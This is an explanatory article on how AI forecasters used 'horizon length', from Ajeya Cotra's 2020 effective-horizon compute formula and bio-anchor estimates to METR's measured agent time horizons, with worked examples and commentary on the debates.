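# Horizon length in AI forecasting before agent time horizons were measured

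## Two ways of tying AI progress to time

AI forecasters have used "horizon" for two different lengths of time. One is how long a person would need for the longest task an AI system can do. The other is how long a system must practise during training before its developers can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt.

A person handles a customer's call in about ten minutes but runs a company for years. If an AI system can handle the call but cannot yet run the company, the longest task it can do lies somewhere between ten minutes and several years. Task length also affects how long developers wait for feedback when they train the system. If they adjust it and let it take a call, they know about ten minutes later whether it solved the customer's problem. An adjustment to how it runs a company might take years to show up in the accounts.

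The length of a task is a property of a finished system, while the wait for a verdict is a property of training. They are easy to confuse because both are short for the call and long for the company. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included the wait in a 2020 forecast. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and, later, the evaluation group METR graded systems by the length of task.

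### What training costs

The systems in these forecasts are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network attempts a task, and the training procedure scores the attempt and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have raised the score. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes, called training compute, in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in its 2022 summary of Cotra's report that Google trained its language model PaLM with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

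Researchers have also found fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, between a network's size, the amount of data it trains on and how well it performs. One of these laws is that a network with more parameters needs more training data. A larger network also needs more arithmetic for each piece of data, so training it takes more computation for both reasons.

A modern language model usually goes through two kinds of training. In pretraining, it predicts the next word of an existing text, so each prediction can be checked immediately. In reinforcement learning, it acts, for instance by playing a game or writing a program, and receives a reward that depends on the result. The reward may come long after the actions that earned it. Designers therefore choose a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. This rate determines the discount horizon, which is roughly how many steps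 ahead rewards still count. If each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a number $\gamma$ just below 1, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of about 100 steps. A program playing an old Atari video game might make fifteen moves a second, in which case 100 steps would last a little under seven seconds.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra gave the same figure, 7 seconds, for the Atari programs of 2015. She put the discount horizon at 5 to 10 minutes for the programs that played the strategy games Dota and StarCraft in 2020. She took the increase as a sign of the field's direction, because harder and more realistic tasks seemed to her to need longer horizons.

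A scaling law gives a number of data points but doesn't specify what counts as one. Cotra's "effective horizon length" had to fill that gap. Her examples in the interview differ in how long feedback takes. A language model gets feedback after predicting one word, and a StarCraft program gets it after winning or losing a ten-minute game. A person might work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. An animal lives for years before it is clear whether it reproduced. People read three or four words a second, so a ten-minute game lasts about as long as reading two thousand words. If a network needs a billion data points either way, and does the same amount of arithmetic for each second of experience, learning from whole games takes about two thousand times as much computation as learning from single words.

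The calculation becomes absurd for running a company. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, points out in its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding a company a billion times a day.

### How the two lengths come apart

A system may still be able to do tasks longer than the ones it practised. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains why in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a lay summary of Cotra's report. He imagines a model that gets a million tries at reading a half-finished essay and writing a good next sentence. Once it does this well, it can write an entire essay by repeating the step. An essay takes a person hours, but the model can learn to write one from feedback on single sentences.

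The same may be true of the customer's call. The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that perhaps 90 percent of the training of AI systems was next-word prediction and another 9 percent was simple coding problems and short essays. If those figures are roughly right, a model that can talk a customer through a ten-minute problem did not learn to do so mainly by completing ten-minute calls and getting feedback on how they went.

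The mismatch can also run in the other direction. The head of a company might need an hour to set the price of a new product, and a year to learn from the sales figures whether the price was right. The task is an hour's work for a finished system, but training a system on it means waiting a year for the result, unless the developers can reward an earlier sign of success, such as an experienced manager's opinion. Developers routinely do this, but the early sign may be a poor guide to the eventual result.

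It is an open empirical question how far long tasks require long waits in training. If running a company breaks down into pieces that a system can learn separately and quickly, then a company-running AI might be fairly cheap to train. Otherwise, every data point could take months or years. Karnofsky reported that the technical reviewers of Cotra's work found its treatment of this question the most contentious part of the analysis.

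### Why forecasters in 2020 estimated compute

Cotra wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the economy would be comparable to an industrial revolution. She defined this as growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her forecast started from the cost of training, which may seem odd, since the natural method would be to plot the ability of AI systems over time and extend the line.

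The difficulty was choosing what to put on the vertical axis. Cotra told Filan that she had heard people reason that AI had automated only 0.1 percent of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away. She had also heard that AI had already solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that putting the parts together would take only a couple of years. She called the whole approach "subjective impressiveness extrapolation". She thought that doing it systematically, with all the rival axes included, would produce more uncertainty than her own method did.

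Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), similarly expected experts to fiercely dispute any axis that a forecaster proposed. He considered several orders in which abilities might arrive. AI might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would show few signs of being able to do science until very late. Or it might do whatever a human can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. He thought this progression could also be confusing, with no obvious way to forecast from it. Four years later, METR used human time as its axis.

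Existing benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for scoring AI systems, did not help much either, because each covered a limited range of difficulty and good systems soon scored near the top. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's metric, said the field still had no general way to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7, from 2025.

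A forecaster could instead ask experts for dates. Karnofsky found the main result of a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers close to his own forecast, but he doubted that the respondents had thought hard about the question. Their median date for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. A subset was asked a differently worded question, when all occupations would be fully automatable, and gave a median of about 2138. The two answers are almost eighty years apart, although the first development should lead quickly to the second.

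Compute had none of these problems, because it comes in a single unit that people can count. Epoch AI's summary gives further reasons to think compute mattered most. Many of the methods behind recent AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much more powerful hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Karnofsky compared this kind of forecast to watching a thermometer in a pan of water. There are no bubbles at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, but someone who knows the boiling point can tell that the water is going to boil.

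This method requires an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI needs. Cotra named Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among earlier forecasters who had based theirs on the human brain. They estimated the brain's computing power, worked out when a machine of that power would cost $1,000 or $10,000, and tended to expect human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the right program, and that finding the program takes a great deal of computation. In machine learning, developers search for the program by training. The amount of computation this takes depends on how long each data point lasts, so Cotra's estimate included a length of time.

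Because Cotra measured progress in compute, she estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative model, but she told Filan that a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay the model itself. Although she used a single unit, her estimates of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### From Cotra's draft to METR's measurement

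Cotra (2020) released *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment and warned that many of its numbers were still changing. About a year later, Ngo formulated a framework he called t-AGI, which compares an AI system with human experts who have only a limited time t for each task. AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that can do whatever people can do. Ngo first shared the framework widely in May 2023, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), along with a list of predictions. METR published its first measurements of agent time horizons on 19 March 2025.

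METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the time humans take to complete tasks at which the agent is likely to succeed at a set rate, usually 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to express AI capabilities in terms of human time, and list Cotra's report among the places where similar concepts had appeared. On their tasks, mostly from software engineering, GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. In November 2026, METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty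 and colleagues, 2026), warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

According to METR (2026), a twelve-hour time horizon represents the amount of human labour a system can replace, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks much faster than people do. People often misread the number as the time the model can work by itself. METR's tests of finished agents also do not measure Cotra's quantity, which is the time that training had to wait for feedback.

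The AI Futures Project used both quantities in its explanation of METR's graph. It quoted Cotra's definition at length and noted in a footnote that its own use of "horizon" comes more directly from Ngo's. It used Cotra's idea to explain METR's result, saying that AI agents struggle with long tasks because so much of their training consists of short ones.

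## Effective horizon length and the training compute formula

In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Cotra defined effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change to the model (a "perturbation") made it better or worse at its task.

Cotra measured effective horizon length in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of data or experience that would occupy a person for one second, which for text is three or four words. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), her full draft report on transformative AI (TAI), uses the same scale to describe whole training runs. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need about 3,000 years to read. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota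 2 played for 7,000 subjective years. Subjective time can pass much faster than clock time. Cotra imagined a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem and finishes in a few hours.

Along with her definition, Cotra listed several factors that increase the amount of data needed. True feedback may be sparse, as when a company closes its accounts once a year. Developers can use a substitute, such as customers' ratings of each call, but the ratings may be noisy, or biased towards agents who hand out refunds. An action may take a long time to have an effect. Luck may obscure the effect, as in poker, where the better player still loses many hands. Some inputs are rare but very important. A driving program may cover thousands of miles before a child runs into the road, and until then a change that made it worse at stopping for children would look harmless. She expected reinforcement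 learning to have longer horizons than prediction, with much variation within each.

Taken literally, the definition gives long horizons even to short games, but Cotra did not use it this way. If a change raises a program's chance of winning a ten-minute game from 50 to 51 percent, developers would need roughly 10,000 games, or ten weeks of play, to be fairly sure that the improvement was not luck. In her interview with Filan, Cotra described the horizon as the time a model spends doing things in series before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, so a ten-minute game counts as one data point with a horizon of ten minutes. The number of games goes into another part of her formula.

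Filan suspected that the horizon was another name for randomness in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but different, and used ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to explain. If developers tell the model only one time in ten whether it labelled a picture correctly, it needs many more pictures, but it can process them all in parallel. A model learning to make a pot of coffee may get perfectly clear feedback, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, waited for the coffee to boil and poured it.

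Filan then asked why the difference mattered for an estimate of total computation, since both kinds of task require more of it. Cotra replied that she was willing to assume future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons had been getting longer. Her reply implies a narrower definition of horizon length than her written one, which includes noise and luck. The narrower definition seems better for her purpose because she estimated the number of data points from existing training runs, which were already noisy. A forecaster who also let noise lengthen the horizon would count some of the noise twice.

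### The formula

Cotra estimated training compute by multiplying three quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does in each subjective second, $H$ is the number of subjective seconds in one effective horizon, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of effective horizons it must go through in training. The units of seconds and horizons cancel, leaving FLOP.

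| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Value in the video game example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | Computation needed to run the model | FLOP per subjective second | $10^{11}$ |
| $H$ | Effective horizon length | Subjective seconds per effective horizon | 3,600 |
| $P$ | Number of parameters | A plain count | $3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| $\alpha$ | How steeply the need for data rises with $P$ | None | 0.8 |
| $K$ | Overall level of the need for data | Effective horizons | 1,700 |

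The term $KP^{\alpha}$ is a scaling law like those researchers had fitted to existing networks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained where the exponent came from in a summary he posted in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*. Many theoretical results suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make $\alpha$ equal to 1. One study of language models implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and a study of a wider set of tasks gave 1.39. Cotra trusted the language model study more and chose a median of 0.8, with a lot of uncertainty. At 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

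A larger model also takes more compute to run. Cotra estimated that a typical network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and that it would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep up with a person. She chose a figure towards the upper end of the combined range, about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. If a model has ten times as many parameters, each subjective second of training takes ten times as much compute and the training lasts 6.3 times as long, so total training compute rises 63-fold. A tenfold increase in $H$ raises the total tenfold.

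Training compute is therefore less sensitive to $H$ than to model size, but Cotra was much less certain of $H$'s value. She considered values from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years, a factor of a billion. Shah put the centre of Cotra's estimates for a model capable of transforming the economy at about $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, so changing the horizon alone could move the estimate from $10^{30}$ to $10^{39}$ FLOP. In the draft, Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty, but in the interview a year later she ranked it second in importance, after the computing power of the human brain, which affects all of her estimates.

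### Learning a new video game

Cotra applied the formula to learning an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does, a problem that AI had not solved by July 2020. Existing programs had mastered particular games after an enormous amount of practice, but she knew of no strong demonstration of a program that could learn a new one that quickly. Doing so would take meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning. She wanted to see whether the compute required for training could explain why nobody had managed it.

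In ordinary training, a data point might be one move or one game. Here the model has to practise an unfamiliar game for a while before anyone can judge how well it learns. People usually need several hours to get good at a new game. Cotra assumed one subjective hour, so $H$ is 3,600.

She based the size of the model on animal brains. A mouse brain has about $10^{12}$ synapses, and she assumed it runs at about $10^{12}$ FLOP per second. She had seen solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviours, and more ambiguous evidence for smaller animals. She therefore assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with $F = 10^{11}$ and $P = 3 \times 10^{9}$.

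The number of data points comes first:

$$K P^{\alpha} = 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 1{,}700 \times 3.8 \times 10^{7} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{10}$$

This is 65 billion practice sessions of an hour each, or more than seven million years of play. One session takes $3{,}600 \times 10^{11} = 3.6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. Multiplying the two gives

$$3.6 \times 10^{14} \times 6.5 \times 10^{10} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

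which Cotra rounded to $2 \times 10^{25}$. It is about nine times the training compute of PaLM. At $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost about $200 million.

At this point in the draft, Cotra mistakenly printed $10^{11}$, the value of $F$, where $P$ belongs. With that number, the formula gives $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and a cost of almost $4 billion. Her stated answer follows from $3 \times 10^{9}$ parameters, the figure she gives a few lines earlier, so only the printed expression is wrong.

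The horizon accounts for most of the cost. If the same model could learn from data points one second long, the formula would give $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which costs about $65,000.

Cotra concluded that the lack of such a model was unsurprising, since few people would pay $200 million for a program that learns video games. This shows that the formula was compatible with the state of AI in 2020, but it is weak evidence that the formula is right, because the model also wouldn't have existed if researchers had not known how to train it at any price.

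### Episodes, discounting and context windows

Several other lengths in machine learning look like the effective horizon, and people sometimes use them in its place.

An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a whole game. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but Cotra reported that OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of only about 2 minutes. She gave Filan a longer figure, 5 to 10 minutes. She thought a short horizon was enough largely because the program was so strong in fast combat. It beat people even though its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

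She also invented an example to show how a task can include a very long wait and still have a short horizon on average. A simulated creature has to control a large number of muscles in order to move, and it earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is complicated, but the creature can find out almost at once whether it is moving. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is hardly anything to learn. If the first skill takes $N$ data points and the second takes $M$, the average horizon is

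$$\frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^{4}}{N + M}$$

With a million short data points and a hundred long ones, this comes to about 2 steps. Cotra was not sure how closely real training resembles the example. It is hard to say what share of a network is used for any one skill, or whether networks divide up that way at all.

The discount horizon is closer to what she meant. In Shah's summary, the effective horizon of a reinforcement learning task is the length of the episode or the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, whichever is smaller. This is a convenient rule for a forecaster, since developers often publish $\gamma$. But they also choose it, and they can choose one that is too low for the job. If they gave a company-running program a discount horizon of two minutes, it would get plenty of quick feedback and learn to look after the next two minutes of the company's life. Whether a change made it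 better at running the company would still take much longer to establish. (Reinforcement learning theorists have also used "effective horizon" for something else, roughly the number of steps a program must search ahead to find its next good move.)

A language model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. GPT-3 could use up to 2,048 tokens, or about ten minutes of reading, to make each prediction, but during training it received feedback after every token. On Cotra's account of a data point, its training horizon was therefore a fraction of a second.

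Shah and another reader of the draft disagreed about whether it makes sense to speak of GPT-3's horizon length. The other reader had been impressed by how much GPT-3 learned with such a short horizon. Shah replied that the phrase felt like a type error because, in his view, horizon length is a property of a task, and GPT-3 could do many tasks. He would say only that none of them could have a horizon longer than 2,048 tokens. By his count, GPT-3 had seen around 100 million passages of that length in training, so he thought it made sense that it could do some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens.

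The other reader pointed to Cotra's text, where $H$ is the number of subjective seconds per sample. A model processes samples during training, so a trained model has an average horizon. Shah conceded that this fitted the definition. He thought the ambiguity arose because Cotra had assumed that developers would train a model for a single task, in which case the model's horizon and the task's are the same. The two differ when developers train a model on ordinary text and then train it a little further on something longer. Even so, Shah wanted $H$ to be a property of the task, because a forecaster would expect AI to summarise documents well before it makes a good personal assistant, even if both abilities start from the same language model, and he could find no other term in the formula that would account for the gap.

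Cotra's usage leaves it unclear whether effective horizon length is a property of the model or of the task. In a footnote, she described GPT-3's effective horizon as relatively short on the tasks people gave it after training, which defines the horizon in terms of both.

The other reader's version is the right one for calculating the compute used in a training run, because that compute depends on what the model processed. But a forecaster then can't determine $H$ from the task alone, because it depends on how developers decide to train, and a clever method may turn a long task into many short ones. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* later gave this as one reason to doubt that horizon length could be used to estimate the compute for transformative AI.

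### Data, seconds or seconds per sample

One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* was "very confused" by effective horizon length and asked what its units were. Cotra had defined it as an amount of data, which suggested a unit of information, but then stated it in subjective seconds, and in the formula as subjective seconds per sample. The commenter supposed that one could convert data into seconds by measuring how long a human brain takes to process it, but called this "an implicit leap of faith".

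Part of the confusion is only about labels. The formula works if effective horizons are units to be counted, like laps, and $H$ is the length of one. Cotra herself switched labels in the draft, writing the same 3,600 as seconds per data point in a variant of the video game calculation.

The amount of data that counts as a subjective second does not affect $F \times H$ as long as both numbers use the same definition. If Cotra had defined a subjective second of text as one word instead of four, the model would do a quarter as much computation in each subjective second, but every horizon would last four times as many seconds. The definition matters when $F$ and $H$ are estimated separately. For a transformative model, Cotra took $F$ from estimates of the brain's computing power and $H$ partly from how long people and animals take to do things. Both have to refer to the same human second, and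 it is not obvious what that means for data that no person would ever read or watch.

The choice of data point can cause larger errors. Researchers who study language models usually count each token as one data point, but they could count each full context window instead. GPT-3 would then have about two thousand times fewer data points, each two thousand times longer, and the total would be the same. But the choice changes the estimate when a forecaster applies the count to a different task. Suppose $K$ in the video game example came from counting tokens. If Cotra had counted context windows, $K$ would have been about two thousand times smaller, while a practice session would still have lasted an hour, so the estimated cost would have fallen from over $200 million to a little over $100,000.

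The commenter also asked why the definition needs to involve perturbations, and thought the quantity to estimate was something like the time a transformative model needs to use a data point as productively as a person would. The perturbation test gives a reason to prefer the token as the data point for a language model. The model gets feedback on every token, so a token is about the smallest piece of text that can show whether a change helped. For the model that learns video games, the equivalent is the hour of practice. The definition lets us compare data points from different tasks by how much they reveal about a change to the model.

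It is still an assumption that training samples are equally informative whatever their horizon length. The result of an hour's practice might carry more or less information about a model than one predicted word does. As a partial check, Shah reported that estimating the scaling law from recent reinforcement learning runs instead of from language models can change the results by about a factor of ten. That is small compared with the billion-fold range of horizons, but it is based on the few long-horizon tasks that developers had managed to train on by 2020.

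### Why proportional?

Cotra wrote that she would expect the total training data to double if a task's effective horizon doubled. A commenter called Vaniver asked where this linear relationship came from. The horizon seemed equivalent to the optimal batch size, the number of data points a model should process before each parameter update, and Vaniver saw no clear reason for total data to grow linearly with it. Vaniver suggested treating the shape of the relationship as uncertain too, since the data requirement might grow exponentially with the horizon, or only logarithmically.

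In the video game example, the training cost depends heavily on how it scales with the horizon. If cost is proportional to horizon, moving from one second to one hour multiplies it by 3,600. If cost rose with the square root of the horizon, it would increase by a factor of 60, to about $4 million. If it rose with the square, the training run would cost more than $800 billion.

Vaniver had a historical reason for caring about the shape. Many people had dismissed the reinforcement learning algorithms of about 2015 as a route to general AI because the amount of data they needed grew exponentially, and Vaniver thought this dismissal was right. But Vaniver also thought that better algorithms mostly slow or eliminate the exponential growth, rather than just running 10 percent faster, and that either change could make a hopeless approach practical.

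Cotra agreed that uncertainty about the shape was "a big deal". She thought it had already influenced her forecast implicitly, by leading her to put more weight on short horizons and on the possibility that transformative AI would need more compute than any of her estimates. She still predicted that clean, artificial cases would show a proportional relationship. For example, she expected that inserting a blank screen or a frame of static between every two normal frames of an Atari game or StarCraft would double the computation needed for training.

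The computation doubles if the program needs the same number of games as before, because it has to process twice as many frames per game, half of which contain nothing to learn. But this example lengthens the game only by padding it. A real task that takes twice as long usually involves more decisions, which makes it harder to tell which of them were responsible for the result. The program might then need more games as well as longer ones. Doubling could also be an overestimate, because a longer task may reuse skills that the program has already learned on shorter ones.

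The formula therefore needs evidence that the number of data points stays the same when each one gets longer. If it does, training compute grows in proportion to their length. Existing research offered little evidence. Someone answering the forum question *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* pointed out that studies of scaling in reinforcement learning usually took a fixed game and measured how performance improved with the number of episodes. As far as they knew, nobody had measured how much harder it was to learn longer versions of the same game. In games such as chess and Go, length also depends on the opponent's strength, so comparing long games with short ones would mix the difficulty of a longer game with that of a stronger opponent.

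## How long a horizon would transformative AI need?

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra had no example whose effective horizon length she could measure. Instead, she divided the range of plausible values into three hypotheses and gave each a probability.

All three describe a model of the same size and differ only in horizon length. The model does about $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

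| Hypothesis | Effective horizon length (subjective time) | Middle of the range | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ FLOP | 15% |

The remaining 35 percent went to other ways of estimating the compute, and to the possibility that all her estimates were too low.

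Within each range, Cotra treated every factor of ten as equally likely. In the short range, a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000 seconds, so the middle of the range is 32 seconds rather than 500.

The long range's lower bound of 8.8 hours is probably a mistake. Cotra wrote that each range spans a factor of a thousand and that the middle of the long range is about a year. Both statements are true only if the long range starts at 1.7 weeks, where the medium range ends. Epoch AI uses that starting point in its summary.

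The table follows Cotra's draft. Epoch AI also gives different medians, $10^{32}$ FLOP for short horizons and $10^{37}$ for long ones, and swaps the two probabilities. The medians may differ only because of rounding. Each range is a thousand times longer than the one before, so one would expect medians of about $3 \times 10^{31}$ and $3 \times 10^{37}$ on either side of $3 \times 10^{34}$. On a logarithmic scale, these lie halfway between Cotra's figures and Epoch AI's.

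Cotra put the price of computation in 2020 at $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the short-horizon median would cost $100 trillion, more than the world's economic output that year, and the long-horizon median would cost ten million times as much. She expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to lower the cost, but how far it has to fall depends on the horizon.

### Work that needs only short horizons

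Cotra thought that methods close to those of 2020 could produce short-horizon models that automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the work people do. One of her examples was answering customers' calls. Developers would train a model to predict internet text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors.

The horizon for handling customer calls could be as long as a whole call, but she guessed that it would be much shorter. Much of the training would go into producing sensible English, which the model can learn a word at a time. The right reply also often depends on what the customer has just said, not on how the call will end. She expected the same of routine programming, booking appointments, looking up papers and repetitive factory work, all of which come in short chunks that developers can score.

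Her definition of transformative AI requires the economy to grow ten times faster, which automating all of this would not achieve. She bases her case for long horizons on what a model would need beyond these abilities.

### The argument from evolution

Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Hand-written learning algorithms were far less efficient and not on track to catch up, so developers would have to train a model to be an efficient learner. Evolution did this with animals, whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take that long to find out which of two similar models learns better.

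She called this a "naive" default and listed several ways developers might get by with shorter horizons. These possibilities affect different steps of the argument.

**Learning on the job.** To be transformative, a model trained in 2020 would have had to double the size of the economy by about 2024. Cotra saw two ways it might do so. It could take over a wide range of jobs, and would have to learn each one roughly as a new employee does. Or it could speed up research into another powerful technology by much more than ten times. Human researchers could not keep up with such a model, so it would have to absorb new ideas with very little help. In both cases it would meet problems its training data did not fully cover.

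Some valuable work can be divided into short, separate tasks. A venture capitalist studies a company for a few days, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next one. A model that did this better than any person would be worth a lot even if it could not keep up a professional relationship for years. Cotra saw the same pattern in parts of law, medicine, consulting and computer security. If people did the rest of the job, AI might transform the economy without learning everything a person can learn.

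The investment itself may take years to succeed or fail, but Cotra pointed out that the model only has to run at the beginning, when it makes its decision. Simulating a market should take much less compute than running the model, so the extra years add little to the training compute. They would still delay developers who had to wait for results from the real world.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's parameters, is inefficient because it applies the same simple rule to every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies and change only the beliefs it affects. Cotra noted that professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's program AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every topic than any person has read, but was still much less useful than a person in nearly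 every job that involves language.

The comparison slightly favors the human StarCraft player, who already knows how to see, move a mouse and read instructions, and may owe some of this to evolved instincts. But even if we count all twenty years of a young player's life as practice, AlphaStar still needed 20,000 times as much.

Cotra's reasons for shorter horizons are all compatible with this step, but her "lifetime anchor" hypothesis is not. It bases the training compute on the computation a person's brain does between birth and age 32, which is about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly to allow for less efficient algorithms, which gave a median of about $10^{27}$ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative model already. She therefore gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies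 could already afford, which raised the median to about $10^{28}$ FLOP, and she gave the hypothesis a probability of only 5 percent.

If ordinary training can't produce an efficient learner, developers can use meta-learning, where each data point is an attempt to learn something. For a skill that takes a person three months to learn, each attempt might also last three subjective months. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but Cotra did not think this showed that meta-learning takes little compute. Most of those tasks would take a person less than a minute, and they could do them from the description alone.

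One way to avoid such long attempts is to break the thinking into short steps. Someone who sells a company can usually explain the decision this way. For example, the offer was good because the company was not worth much, and it was not worth much because it would need many more customers to justify a higher price. Cotra suggested training a model on short steps like these and then running thousands of them in a chain. Developers could then train the model to reach the chain's conclusion directly, and build longer chains from the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned similarly. It searched through many possible continuations to find a good move, and its network then learned to choose that move without the search.

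A model might also apply what it learned on short problems to longer ones. If it practises arithmetic on one-digit numbers, then two-digit, then three-digit ones, the easiest way to do well may be to learn the actual rules, which are exact and work for numbers of any length. But it is much less clear that a person who can run a shop for a day has learned how to run it for ten years.

AI systems have since completed some very long tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes results from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR in which AI systems re-implement existing programs. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR estimated that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. If Opus 4.7 was trained mostly on short data points, this is evidence that a model can do much longer work than it was trained on.

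It is less certain how far the evidence extends to other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), predicted that AI systems would reach time horizons of years or even decades by the end of that year. This prediction was for a 50 percent success rate on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90 percent success rate, the predicted horizon was more like hours or days. A commenter thought AI systems succeeded on the very long tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to break up and delegate, and expected weaker results on work that would be hard to hand to "a giant team of low-context humans".

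Learning an unfamiliar science seems hard to divide among many people, because each month's study depends on what the student understood in the months before. A thousand newcomers who each read one page could not do it together. The programming results are therefore better evidence for Cotra's point about short steps than for the claim that a model can become an efficient learner without long practice.

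**The length of a generation.** Cotra noted that many animals can learn things their ancestors never had to do. Dogs, for example, train for months to guide blind people or find explosives. She inferred that natural selection had improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, by shaping animals' brain structure, what they pay attention to and how they develop when young. A slight improvement in this ability affects how many offspring an animal has only over the course of its life, so a generation is a natural estimate of the horizon.

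The long-horizon hypothesis takes only the length of each trial from evolution. It assumes that the number of trials follows the scaling law for neural networks. The idea that training would take as much computation as evolution did is a separate hypothesis, the "evolution anchor", which has a median of $10^{41}$ FLOP and to which she gave a probability of 10 percent.

The length of an evolutionary trial may be a poor guide to the horizon needed, because evolution could select animals only through their descendants. A developer can check how well a model learns by teaching it a new skill in the morning and testing it in the afternoon. Cotra made a related point about the evolution anchor: artificial environments could test for the desired behaviour much more cleanly than natural ones. An afternoon's test would miss any part of learning that matters only over months, such as noticing that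 a line of research has stopped producing results. Much of the difference between the medium and long hypotheses is over whether such parts are important.

Developers can also train a model on people's ratings or have it imitate experts. Cotra compared such a model to a small child, who mostly wants adults' approval now. Adults approve of homework and brushing teeth, so the child does things that will pay off years later without having to learn about the payoff from experience. If recognising a good action is much easier than carrying one out, a small second network can learn to predict people's ratings from relatively few examples and then score the main model's attempts millions of times. This works only to the extent that the raters know what leads to good long-term results.

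People can plan for outcomes much more than a generation away, although evolution never tested their ancestors on such plans within a single trial. Cotra took this as a reason to expect at least some generalisation from shorter horizons to longer ones.

Finally, there may not be much to learn over the longest periods. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, which limits how much evolution can have stored in it. Cotra's "genome anchor" assumes a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about $7.5 \times 10^{8}$. It keeps horizons of 1 to 32 years but needs far fewer data points, so the median compute estimate falls to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for the long-horizon hypothesis.

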